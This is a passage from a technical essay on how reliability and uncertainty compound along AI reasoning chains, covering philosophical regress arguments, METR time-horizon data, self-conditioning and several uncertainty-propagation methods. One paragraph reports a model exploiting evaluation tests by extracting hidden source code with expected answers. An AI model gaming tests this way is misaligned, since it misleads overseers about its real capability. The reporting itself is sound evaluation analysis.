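Pollock is right about the formula, but his example doesn't support the maximum either. If people confirm a statement only when it is invented, the maximum is too high. If the roots are independent, it is too low, unless the agent treats A and B as a single combined reason, which he allows. The maximum is sensible when nobody knows how two roots are related, because c1 has support whenever A holds, whatever happens to B. The minimum is the highest possible value for a claim that needs several premises. Used together, the two rules can give too little credit for extra evidence and reduce confidence too little for extra steps, which makes them awkward for an agent that writes long chains.

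### Accepting each step outright

A system can also accept any step whose reliability is above some threshold, say 0.95, and treat it as true from then on, without carrying a number forward. In a chain of 20 steps, each with reliability 0.98, every step passes, so the system accepts the conclusion too.

In the lottery paradox, exactly one of a million tickets wins. The claim "ticket 1 will lose" has a probability of 0.999999, which passes any reasonable threshold, and so does the same claim about every other ticket. Together these claims entail that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. *Probabilistic consequence relations* (2024) treats this as the best-known example of the general fact that classically valid arguments preserve certainty but may not preserve high probability when their premises are uncertain. In the paradox of the preface, an author reasonably believes each statement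 in her book, but also reasonably believes that some of them are bound to be wrong, as she writes in the preface.

Edgington uses the two puzzles to argue against the view that belief is all or nothing. Someone who believes two things can normally believe both together, but repeating that step a thousand times is a mistake. Degrees of belief explain why, since each conjunction can add a little uncertainty, which is negligible for one step but serious when added up over many.

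The lottery also tests the numerical rules. For "no ticket will win", the weakest link gives 0.999999 and the product gives 0.37, although the claim is impossible. The product fails because the tickets aren't independent: if one wins, the others must lose. Adams's bound gives 0, which is exactly right here because no two premises can be false together.

Pollock avoids the paradox differently. For any given ticket, the agent can argue that one ticket must win and all the others will lose, so this one will win. That argument is as strong as the argument that it will lose, so the two cancel out and the agent accepts neither claim about any ticket. This works for a lottery, but a store of notes is more like the book with the preface. Suppose the store contains 1,000 notes, each with a 0.98 probability of being correct. If the agent has no reason to think that one of them is wrong, the weakest-link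 principle assigns 0.98 to the claim that they are all correct. If it does have such a reason, such as its own error rate, the same cancelling argument seems to apply to every note, and the agent would have to give up all 1,000.

An agent can use acceptance labels safely if it applies the threshold to the whole chain, which requires storing the chain's confidence with each label. If the threshold is 0.90 and each step has a confidence of 0.98, the agent can take five steps from a source known with certainty before a sixth brings the conclusion below the threshold.

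### What follows from a wrong premise

So far the calculations have mostly concerned whether every step goes right. A claim can also turn out true after an earlier one was false, and the full formula for a claim q with a premise p includes those cases:

P(q) = P(q | p) × P(p) + P(q | not p) × P(not p)

Suppose the step from the trial report to c2 has a reliability of 0.95, and c2 still has a probability of 0.3 if the report is unsound. The probability that c2 is true is then 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.885. The product 0.95 × 0.9 alone gives 0.855.

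Atkinson and Peijnenburg trace a famous mistake by C. I. Lewis and Bertrand Russell to leaving out the second term. Lewis argued in 1929 that all probable knowledge must rest on something certain. Otherwise, he thought, one would have to keep multiplying numbers below 1, and the probability of any conclusion would sink to zero. Russell made the same argument in 1948. Hans Reichenbach pointed out the missing term to both, and Russell conceded within weeks. Lewis still doubted that an endless chain of probabilities could converge to anything but zero, and asked for a proof. Reichenbach apparently hadn't given one when he died in 1953.

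The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose every step leads from a true claim to a true one with a probability of 0.95, and from a false claim to a true one with a probability of 0.10. Putting these into the formula gives

P(next claim) = 0.95 × P + 0.10 × (1 − P) = 0.10 + 0.85 × P,

where P is the probability of the claim before. The 0.85 is the difference that the truth of a premise makes to the next claim. The calculation can then start from a first premise that is certainly true and again from one that is certainly false. The gap between the two results shrinks by a factor of 0.85 at every step, so after n steps it is 0.85 to the power n.

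| Steps | First premise true | First premise false | Difference | Every step right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.100 | 0.850 | 0.950 |
| 5 | 0.815 | 0.371 | 0.444 | 0.774 |
| 10 | 0.732 | 0.535 | 0.197 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 0.680 | 0.641 | 0.039 | 0.358 |
| 100 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.006 |

Both columns approach 0.667 because gains and losses balance at that level. The next step loses 5% of the two-thirds of claims that are true and turns 10% of the one-third that are false into true ones, and each change is about 3.3% of all claims. In general, if a true claim leads to a true one with probability α, and a false claim leads to a true one with probability β, the share of true claims tends to β / (1 − α + β).

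Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this effect "fading foundations". Their example is a bacterium that may have inherited a trait from its mother. A daughter has the trait with a probability of 0.99 if her mother had it and 0.04 if not. With 100 generations between the first ancestor and the bacterium, the bacterium has the trait with a probability of 0.801 if the first ancestor had it and 0.796 if not.

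The first premise keeps its influence in some chains. If an agent copies a note word for word, the copy is right exactly when the original is, and this remains true after a thousand copies. More generally, the first premise keeps some influence if the steps come close enough to logical equivalence. This requires both 1 − α and β to shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the distance from the conclusion. Steps with fixed, nonzero error rates never meet this condition.

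### What a long chain rests on

Fading foundations refute Lewis's argument, since confidence need not fall to zero as a chain grows. They are less useful to an agent that wants to base its conclusions on a trial report. If A has a probability of 0.9, a claim ten steps away has a probability of 0.71, but the probability that A is true and every step went right is only 0.54. The remaining 0.17 comes from cases where A was false or a step failed, but the final claim was still true.

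If the agent learns that the trial report is unsound, the probability of a claim one step away drops from 0.87 to 0.10, while that of a claim 20 steps away drops only from 0.68 to 0.64. At 20 steps, the agent can assign its conclusion a reasonable probability but can hardly offer the trial as a reason for it. This assumes that each step uses only the claim before it. If the agent goes back to the report at step 15, the report's influence is renewed and starts fading again from there, so rereading a source helps a long chain more than refining the final probability.

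The level at which the chain settles also depends heavily on β, the probability of getting from a false claim to a true one. Lowering β from 0.10 to 0.01 lowers the limit from 0.667 to 0.17. If β is zero, the full formula reduces to the product, and Lewis's conclusion follows after all. A false claim should often lead to a true one by luck when the next claim answers a yes-or-no question, but rarely when it states an exact dose. Tests that always supply a correct premise do not measure β.

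Atkinson and Peijnenburg hold that in an endless chain, all the justification comes from the conditional probabilities, which people can establish by observation, and none comes from the first premise. In their view, justification gradually emerges from the chain as a whole. They also see a practical benefit in being able to trade accuracy against effort. In the example above, going back 29 steps gives a probability within 0.01 of the right one, whatever lies beyond those steps. Stopping there is fine for an agent that needs only a probability, but not for one that may have to withdraw its conclusions.

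Foundationalists, who hold that justification must start from beliefs that don't depend on others, have not accepted this account. *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* grants the mathematics but denies that the chain provides the justification. Someone who knows the two conditional probabilities can deduce the limit in a short, finite argument. Its premise is a general statement about all the links, which can rest on basic beliefs. If the reasoner instead goes from claim to claim, each claim is justified only if the next one is, so the reasoner never reaches a justification. *Infinite Epistemic Regress and Internalism* likewise argues that Atkinson and Peijnenburg do not address the traditional regress problem.

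Podlaskowski and Smith (2014), in *Probabilistic regresses and the availability problem for infinitism*, object that calculating a probability is different from having reasons. They imagine Carl, who is brilliant at calculating conditional probabilities but cannot understand some of the claims involved. He can work out how probable a belief is, but this does not justify him in holding it. Atkinson and Peijnenburg agree about Carl. They think justification requires some conformity to the probability calculus, but that calculation alone is not enough. They also do not object to a foundationalism that accepts fading and lets conditional probabilities carry the empirical content.

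The foundationalist account is more useful for a store of notes because it identifies what the final number depends on. After 20 steps, the figure of 0.68 depends almost entirely on the measurements behind 0.95 and 0.10. Those measurements are evidence about how well the model reasons on questions of a certain kind, and they provide almost no evidence about the drug. The derivation graph should list them as a separate evidence root. If they turn out to be wrong, or come from questions unlike this one, the agent has to recalculate the figure even if the trial report is sound.

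## How errors accumulate in measured model chains

If each step in a chain is 98% reliable and errors are independent, the product rule implies a half-life of about 34 steps, meaning that the probability that every step so far is correct halves about every 34 steps. Researchers can compare this curve with records of agents at work, although most of those records measure task completion rather than the truth of claims.

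### A half-life for AI agents

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the idea to AI agents in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), using data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR had given agents 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and measured each task's length by the time human experts needed to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to its results predicts success half the time.

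Ord supposed that an agent runs the same risk of failure for every minute that a human would need. This risk is called the hazard rate. The agent's success rate on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t / T50),

where T50 is its 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has one chance in four of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Tasks would behave like this if they consisted of many subtasks and failing any one of them failed the whole.

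The formula also predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, which predicts 19 minutes at 80%. METR estimated 15. Ord drew his curve over the results of six agents and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's, which has one more parameter, but he ran no formal test. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks of one to two hours and on none of two to four hours. A constant hazard would predict roughly 36% and 13%. The comparison rests on only 14 tasks, so the mismatch is not clear evidence against the model.

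Human testers departed from the formula in the other direction. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would therefore predict 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing a failed subtask, but noted that pooling people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

### Why the hazard appears to fall

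Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a reanalysis of METR's data convinced him. The reanalysis used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, S(t) = 2^(−(t / T50)^k). When k is 1 the hazard is constant, and when k is below 1 it falls as the task goes on. Every AI agent had a k below 1, mostly around 0.6, while humans had about 0.37. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout the task but about the same k.

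| Task length, as a multiple of the 50% horizon | Constant hazard | AI agents (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

The average hazard among chains that are still correct can fall even if no chain becomes safer, so a falling hazard does not show that getting 20 steps right makes an agent safer at step 21. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy enough for the agent never to fail, and that on the other half it has a 4% chance of failing at each step and cannot recover. The average hazard starts at 2%. After 100 steps it is close to zero, because almost all the chains that are still correct are on easy tasks. The share of correct chains after n steps is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.96^n.

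Now suppose that all tasks are equally hard, and that each step has a 2% chance of making a correct chain wrong and the same chance of correcting a wrong one. The share of correct chains after n steps is again 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.96^n. Success rates by length are therefore not enough to tell whether agents recover from errors or merely find some tasks easy.

Repeated runs of the same task can help tell these cases apart. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours and failed every time on another third. If every run had an even chance of success on every task, six runs would all agree on only about 3% of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 228 tasks and 26 AI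 systems. Repeated runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the chance of success depended only on task length and runs were independent. Much of the apparent fall in the hazard therefore probably comes from differences between tasks, though agents may well recover from some errors too.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks hardly become more difficult for AI as the time a human needs for them rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Under a constant hazard, by contrast, an agent that succeeds on 95% of two-minute tasks would succeed on only 46% of half-hour ones. Over that range, human time is a poor proxy for the number of risky steps.

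For the agent with the drug notes, a reliability of 98% may thus be an average over easier and harder questions. If inferences about dose are among the harder ones, the agent should use the lower figure for them, and it should not raise that figure just because the chain is long.

### The newest time horizons

METR updated its measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The hazard per minute of human time has clearly fallen a long way since Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

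We can learn less from the growth about the shape of the curve. Ord pointed out in 2025 that if the horizons at every success rate grow by the same factor, the hazard must have fallen by that factor at every point in the task. METR's 50% and 80% horizons have grown at a similar pace. But METR cautioned in January 2026 that the two horizons are not fully independent estimates, because it reads both off the same two-parameter curve.

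That curve is sensitive to mistakes on trivial tasks. In a check published in March, METR (2026) recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Failures on those tasks had flattened the fitted curve, so removing them reduced the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and nearly doubled the 80% horizon to more than two hours. METR also tried the Weibull curve, which predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the standard one. Yet Ord notes that the 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve. These data therefore can't establish the 99% horizon, which a system would need if each of its claims had to be 99% reliable.

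Long tasks have been scarce as well. The suite METR (2026) introduced in January had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and by May METR was labelling measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes the capabilities as getting harder to measure.

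### Testing execution alone

An agent can fail a long task because it lacks knowledge, chooses a bad plan or carries out a good plan badly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) removed the first two causes. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The dictionary supplied the knowledge and the sequence of words supplied the plan, so the model only had to carry it out.

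They scored the results in two ways. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistakes so far. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

The main test required Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest performed the first turn almost perfectly, but the task accuracy of the best one, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant turn accuracy of 99%, task accuracy would have stayed above 50% for 68 turns. Turn accuracy declined during the runs, so a fixed error rate per turn doesn't describe them. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task required no more knowledge at turn 50 than at turn 1.

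Accuracy might have declined because the context grew longer or because it came to contain the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that had a chosen error rate, then measured turn accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors to the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. They hypothesize that this happens because a language model learns to produce the likeliest continuation of a text, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with errors.

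Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but size did not eliminate self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history but got worse as the planted error rate rose. Reasoning before answering removed the effect, at least in the Qwen3 models trained to reason, whose accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be partly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers and the set-up deleted the reasoning from earlier turns. Asking models without this training to write out their reasoning did not remove the effect.

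Some simpler remedies had mixed results. Hiding all but the latest turns helped, but this task requires only the latest total, and few research questions can be answered without the earlier steps. Telling the models to recheck their earlier totals helped the Gemma3 models at first, until the extra text filled their context. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made arithmetic errors while doing it.

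Reasoning also let models complete longer tasks in one turn. Without it, even the largest models failed when they had to add more than about six numbers at once. With it, in 2025, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. If the error rate is constant and errors are independent, the longest chain with a success rate of at least s is ln(s) / ln(p) steps, where p is the accuracy of one step. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore extends the longest chain with at least a 50% success rate from about 69 steps to about 693. On the same assumptions, GPT-5's score corresponds to one error in nearly 10,000 additions.

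### What self-conditioning affects

Self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes make further mistakes more likely, cannot cause the first mistake in a run, because the history does not yet contain any mistakes to imitate. The first mistake must come from ordinary unreliability or from the length of the text.

A derivation graph records that a wrong premise endangers the claims derived from it, but it can miss other errors the premise causes. In the experiment, planted errors also lowered turn accuracy, which does not penalize a model for inheriting a wrong total. By analogy, a wrong note about dose could make an agent more likely to get an unrelated note about side effects wrong because both are in its context, even though no arrow in the graph connects them.

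The running total is an artificial task, and real agents can take many routes to a correct result. Sinha and colleagues therefore examined annotated failures from three more realistic tests. They estimate that something similar to self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on the shopping test WebShop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. These figures are much weaker evidence than the experiment because they depend on the researchers' own reading of the annotations, and the researchers did not manipulate the histories.

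### The exponential argument

The AI researcher Yann LeCun used the same arithmetic against autoregressive models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on the tokens before it. As Miranda (2026) states it in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, if each token has a probability e of introducing an error that cannot be undone, an output of T tokens is fully correct with probability (1 − e)^T. With e at 1%, that probability halves about every 70 tokens. This is C. I. Lewis's argument about probable knowledge with tokens in place of beliefs, and it omits the same term, the probability of returning from a wrong state to a right one.

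Miranda accepts the algebra but questions its assumptions that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that they are permanent. The measurements are evidence against the first two, but dropping them does not by itself make long outputs reliable. In the running-total task, falling accuracy makes the results worse than the formula predicts. Differences between tasks slow the average decline, but this does not help with a hard task. As long as every step carries some minimum risk of error, only recovery from errors keeps the probability of being right from falling to zero.

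If each step makes a correct state wrong with probability e and corrects a wrong one with probability r, the limit given earlier for long chains becomes r / (r + e). The following figures use an error rate of 2% per step.

| Steps | No recovery | 10% recovery per step | 50% recovery per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.96 |

Even modest recovery from errors substantially raises the chance that a long chain succeeds, but it hardly matters for short ones. Miranda expects recovery to come from a verifier, such as a program that checks proofs, because the agent can retry a rejected step. He proposes fitting the formula with and without recovery to success rates at different chain lengths, but reports no results. Such a fit could mislead, since a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve as recovery. Counting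 the repairs in the agents' logs would measure recovery more directly.

Agents that finish a week's work write far more than 70 tokens, so they can't be making permanent errors at a rate of 1% per token. Either they make errors very rarely or most of their errors can be undone. Many wrong tokens, such as misspellings, also don't affect any claim.

### Errors that pass between agents

An agent working from another agent's note doesn't see the long history of mistakes that causes self-conditioning, but it often can't see the original evidence either. In the handover experiment with OpenAI's models, a wrong fact carried over into the next note in 60% of cases with GPT-6.1 Sol and 49% with GPT-6 Astra. If those rates held at every handover, 22% of Sol's errors and 12% of Astra's would remain after three handovers.

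The same figures give a rough estimate of how fast new errors enter. In Sol's late notes, 6% of the facts were wrong, and 40% of those errors were gone from the next note. For the share of wrong facts to stay level, new errors would have to affect about 2.4% of facts at each handover. For Astra, the figure is about 2%. Both estimates assume that the notes stay about the same size and that the share of errors really had levelled off.

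A lost hedge is harder to recover than a wrong fact. Once a memory product such as mem0 has turned a casual remark into an unqualified statement, a second summary written only from that statement has no hedge to preserve. The assumption that errors are permanent holds for this kind of change unless the system keeps the original wording.

### Finished tasks and true claims

METR's automatic tests check what an agent delivers at the end. An agent that writes down a false explanation for a bug still succeeds if it notices the mistake and fixes the code, while an agent whose notes are all true fails if it runs out of time. The success rate may therefore be higher or lower than the probability that an agent's intermediate claims are true.

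In June, METR (2026) reported that its estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to exploit the tests. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. A correct answer obtained this way does not support the reasoning that supposedly led to it.

Research conclusions also rarely come with an automatic test. METR's update included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, and that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its internal work,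 and 41 times as long as Google's. He compares different kinds of work, so the ratios don't measure an error in METR's tests, but they are a reason for caution in applying its horizons to an agent that reviews drug trials.

The running total shows the opposite problem, because one wrong addition normally makes every later total wrong, even if the model does the remaining additions correctly. A chain of 100 steps with one error at step 3 has a step accuracy of 99% and 98 false claims. To set the reliabilities in the drug agent's graph, someone would have to check a sample of its notes against both their premises and the facts. The sample should include notes from runs that ended well.

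## Scoring each step and passing uncertainty on

Checking a sample of an agent's notes gives an average reliability, but some steps are much riskier than others. Several methods therefore score each step separately and carry the scores forward to later steps. The score usually comes from a second model's judgement or from signs of uncertainty in the first model's output, such as different answers when the step is rerun.

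### Judging each claim against accepted claims

A model that checks a whole chain at once often approves a valid step from a false premise. Earlier mistakes can mislead a checker as well as the model that made them. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, propose a method called ARES that keeps unsound claims away from the checker. Its inputs are a chain of claims, a probability for each starting claim, and an entailment judge. The judge is a model that returns a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly a set of premises supports a claim. One run has three steps:

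1. Include each starting claim with its given probability.
2. Ask the judge how strongly the claims included so far support the next derived claim.
3. Include that claim with the probability the judge gave, then move on to the next one.

After N runs, the score of a claim is the judge's average answer:

score(claim) = (1/N) × Σ E(claims included in run i, claim)

Here E is the judge's number. If a run leaves a claim out, nothing later in that run can rest on it.

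In the drug example, ARES's scores approach the correct support probabilities for all four claims if the judge is always right. It gets c3 right because it draws only once per run whether the trial report holds, and uses that result for both c1 and c2. But ARES draws step failures separately, so it does not represent a misunderstanding that would make several steps fail at once.

You et al. prove that ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²) runs are enough to bring the scores of all m derived claims within ε of their exact values with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten claims, a margin of 0.1 and a probability of 90%, that means 265 runs. The exact values are the scores the same judge would produce over infinitely many runs, so the guarantee does not cover the judge's own mistakes. For example, a judge that approves everything gives every claim, including unsound ones, a score of 1 with no sampling error.

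To test ARES, You and colleagues built chains from abstract rules and removed one rule, so that later steps lost their support. One chain used a nonexistent rule to get from AZ to SG, then a valid rule to get from SG to C6. A judge that saw the whole chain scored the last step 1.00, while ARES scored it 0. The main measure was macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to sound and unsound steps. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, ARES stayed at 0.89 or higher on chains of up to 50 steps, while the other methods dropped to between 0.3 and 0.4.

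ARES's advantage almost vanished on more natural reasoning. On PRMBench, ARES scored 0.640 and a judge of the whole chain scored 0.643. On DeltaBench, ARES scored 0.708 and a method that trusts all earlier claims scored 0.699. You et al. attribute this to the chains containing few propagated errors and the annotations not always marking them. With the small model Qwen3-4B as the judge, ARES fell to 0.498 on DeltaBench because the model often labeled unsupported claims as supported. Both judges are weak by current standards, so these scores probably understate what ARES could do now.

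### Filtering answers with a calibrated threshold

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate on new cases below a chosen level. Earlier work used it to delete doubtful claims from a model's answer one by one. This can leave a step such as "setting these equal" after one of the two equations has been deleted. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, also require every remaining claim to follow from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge.

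In the main experiment, GPT-4 splits a solution to a maths problem into claims, and GPT-4o draws a graph of which claims depend on which. The model then answers the problem five more times. The fewer of these answers contain a claim, the higher its risk score. The filter drops every claim whose risk score is above the threshold and every claim that depends on a dropped one.

The threshold comes from solutions that people have labelled. For each of them, the method finds how high the threshold can go before an error gets through. With 99 labelled solutions and a target error rate of 10%, it picks a threshold that lets no error through in at least 90 of them. In general, with n labelled solutions and a target error rate α,

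1 − α ≤ P(the filtered answer contains no error) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The lower bound holds even if the graphs are poor, as long as the labels are right and the new problem is exchangeable with the labelled ones. Exchangeable roughly means that it comes from the same source. The upper bound also needs good graphs. On competition maths, the filter made 90% of the answers error-free while keeping close to 80% of the claims. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also gave the filtered answers back to the model to complete. With a 5% target, this cut the error rate from 28% to 10%, whereas a filter that ignored dependencies cut it to 26%.

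The guarantee is an average over problems. If half of the problems are easy and the filter succeeds on 99% of them, it can succeed on only 81% of the hard ones and still reach 90% overall. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that answers are useful, because an empty answer contains no errors. With a 10% error target, 64% of the error-free answers included a correct final result. Combining answers weakens the guarantee. By Adams's bound, a conclusion that needs five filtered answers, each with a 10% chance of an error, is guaranteed only a probability of at least 0.5.

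An agent that reviews drug trials could not use a threshold set on maths problems, because the two kinds of question are not exchangeable. It would also have trouble with claim c1, because an ordinary graph cannot show that either root alone is enough to support the claim. If the graph shows both roots as requirements, dropping the registry also removes c1 and c3, although the trial report still supports them. Rubin-Toles and colleagues note that such cases call for a hypergraph, in which a single arrow can lead from a set of premises.

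Filtering removes bad steps without replacing them. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that checks each statement as the model writes it and, when a check fails, restarts from the verified statements. On a physics test, the system scored 50.1% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 49.8%, so the checking gained little accuracy over a model that just reasons at length.

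### Uncertainty inherited from earlier decisions

Suppose the drug agent is equally likely to search either of two databases, one of which leads it to answer "yes" and the other "no". Once it has chosen a database, it answers with full confidence. A score for the last step alone would indicate no uncertainty, even though a second run might well give the opposite answer.

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, separate these two kinds of uncertainty with entropy, a measure of how widely a model's possible outputs are spread:

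total uncertainty of a step = intrinsic uncertainty + inherited uncertainty

Intrinsic uncertainty is the entropy that remains in the current decision once the earlier decisions are known. Inherited uncertainty is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the earlier decisions reduces the entropy of the current decision. In the database example, the total is one bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss, and all of it is inherited.

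Calculating this exactly would mean following every option at every step. UProp instead runs the task ten times by default, samples ten options at each step, and estimates the inherited part from how much the options at earlier steps differ in wording. Duan and colleagues justify this by assuming that similar decisions lead to similar next steps. But the estimate does not depend on whether a different choice would have changed the answer. If both databases lead to "yes", the answer inherits no uncertainty, yet UProp's estimate is the same as before.

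The UProp paper measures success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over five models, UProp reached 0.771 on tasks in a Linux system and 0.628 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. The best alternative reached 0.748 and 0.593. Leaving out the uncertainty inherited from earlier steps lowered AUROC on the Linux tasks by 0.044 to 0.067, depending on the model.

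An older method, from Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, combines the uncertainties of all N steps into one score:

U = √( (1/N) × Σ (Wᵢ × Uᵢ)² )

Uᵢ is the uncertainty of step i, calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. The weight Wᵢ is larger when the agent seems to have gone off track. A statistical model estimates this from how far the agent's steps have drifted from the question and how poorly its actions match their results. This statistical model needs training on labelled runs. Zhao and colleagues report AUROC improvements of up to 20%.

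SAUP's formula is an average, so uncertainty does not build up along the chain. If every step has a weight of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.02, the score is 0.02 after one step and still 0.02 after 20. If one of the 20 steps has an uncertainty of 0.5, the score is only 0.11, although a conclusion that depends on every step is at least as uncertain as that one. Giving risky steps larger weights only partly offsets this.

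### Passing error probabilities between agents

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, use a rule that does let risk build up. It applies to groups of agents that send each other messages, and it gives each message v an error probability

r(v) = 1 − (1 − u(v)) × Π (1 − α(p,v) × r(p)).

Here u(v) is the chance that the agent makes a mistake of its own, r(p) is the error probability of an earlier message p that the agent read, and α(p,v) is the chance that it accepts p if p is wrong. The product runs over all the messages the agent read. In practice, the agent reports how strongly it accepted each one.

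In one of their examples, three agents work out how many hours each of four painters worked, and a fourth agent summarizes their answers. Two of the three wrongly divide the hours by four. The summarizer accepts the two wrong answers at 0.9 each and the correct one at 0.3, and puts its own chance of error at 0.10. The wrong messages have error probabilities of 0.20 and 0.30, and the correct one 0.05, so the rule gives an error probability of 1 − 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.73 × 0.985 = 0.469. The final answer was wrong, so 0.469 is a much better warning than 0.10.

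The rule assumes that errors in different messages are independent of each other and of the agent's own mistakes. The two agents in the example made the same mistake, so their errors may well have had a common cause. Liu and colleagues also point out that a misleading context can make an agent more likely both to accept wrong messages and to make its own mistakes.

Alternative support causes a bigger problem, because the rule treats every accepted message as one that must be right. In the drug example, with certain steps and full acceptance, it produces these values:

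| Claim | Correct support probability | ARES with a perfect judge | PropUQ-MAS, 1 − r |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| c2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| c3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| c4 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.52 |

Under this rule, adding the registry as a second source for c1 lowers c1's standing from 0.90 to 0.72 instead of raising it to 0.98, as it should. The rule also counts the trial report's risk twice in c3.

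It can still be useful for spotting wrong answers. Liu and colleagues tested groups of four agents built on small open models and found a median relative gain of about 7% in AUROC for final answers. Some gains were much larger, such as a rise from 0.600 to 0.791 on medical questions when Qwen3-8B agents worked in sequence and rated their own confidence. AUROC fell in a few other cases.

The acceptance reports tracked whether errors were repeated. Among messages that followed a wrong one, the share repeating its error rose from 5% at the lowest reported acceptance to 97% at the highest. But setting every report to full acceptance lowered AUROC by no more than 0.015 in eight of nine comparisons, so most of the benefit seems to come from including earlier uncertainty rather than from weighting it by reported acceptance.

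### Why a single score is too little for revision

Shi and colleagues argue in their paper on confidence laundering that a score can show that a decision is risky without showing why or what to do about it. Their later paper, *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), adds that a score leaves out the alternatives, which the next agent needs when new evidence arrives.

Suppose the drug agent gives "the effect grows with dose" a probability of 0.6. The other 0.4 could be divided between "dose makes no difference" and "the effect shrinks at high doses" in many ways. If new data rule out "no difference", the right revision depends on that division:

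| | Grows | No difference | Shrinks | "Grows" after ruling out "no difference" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.86 |
| Agent 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.67 |

Both agents would hand over the same 0.6, and their successor could not tell which revision was correct.

LProp therefore hands over a list of candidate answers, each with a probability and a compressed record of the model's hidden states, the numbers inside the model as it processes text. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network updates the list:

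new weight ∝ [(1 − a) × inherited probability + a × probability from the new evidence] × exp(adjustment)

The network sets the adjustment for each candidate. For some tasks it also sets *a*, the influence of the new evidence. On one statistics question, the first agent gave the wrong option D a probability of 0.92 and the correct option B 0.05. A worked derivation raised B to 0.77, and a check of that derivation raised it to 0.87. Shi and colleagues picked this case afterwards to illustrate the method.

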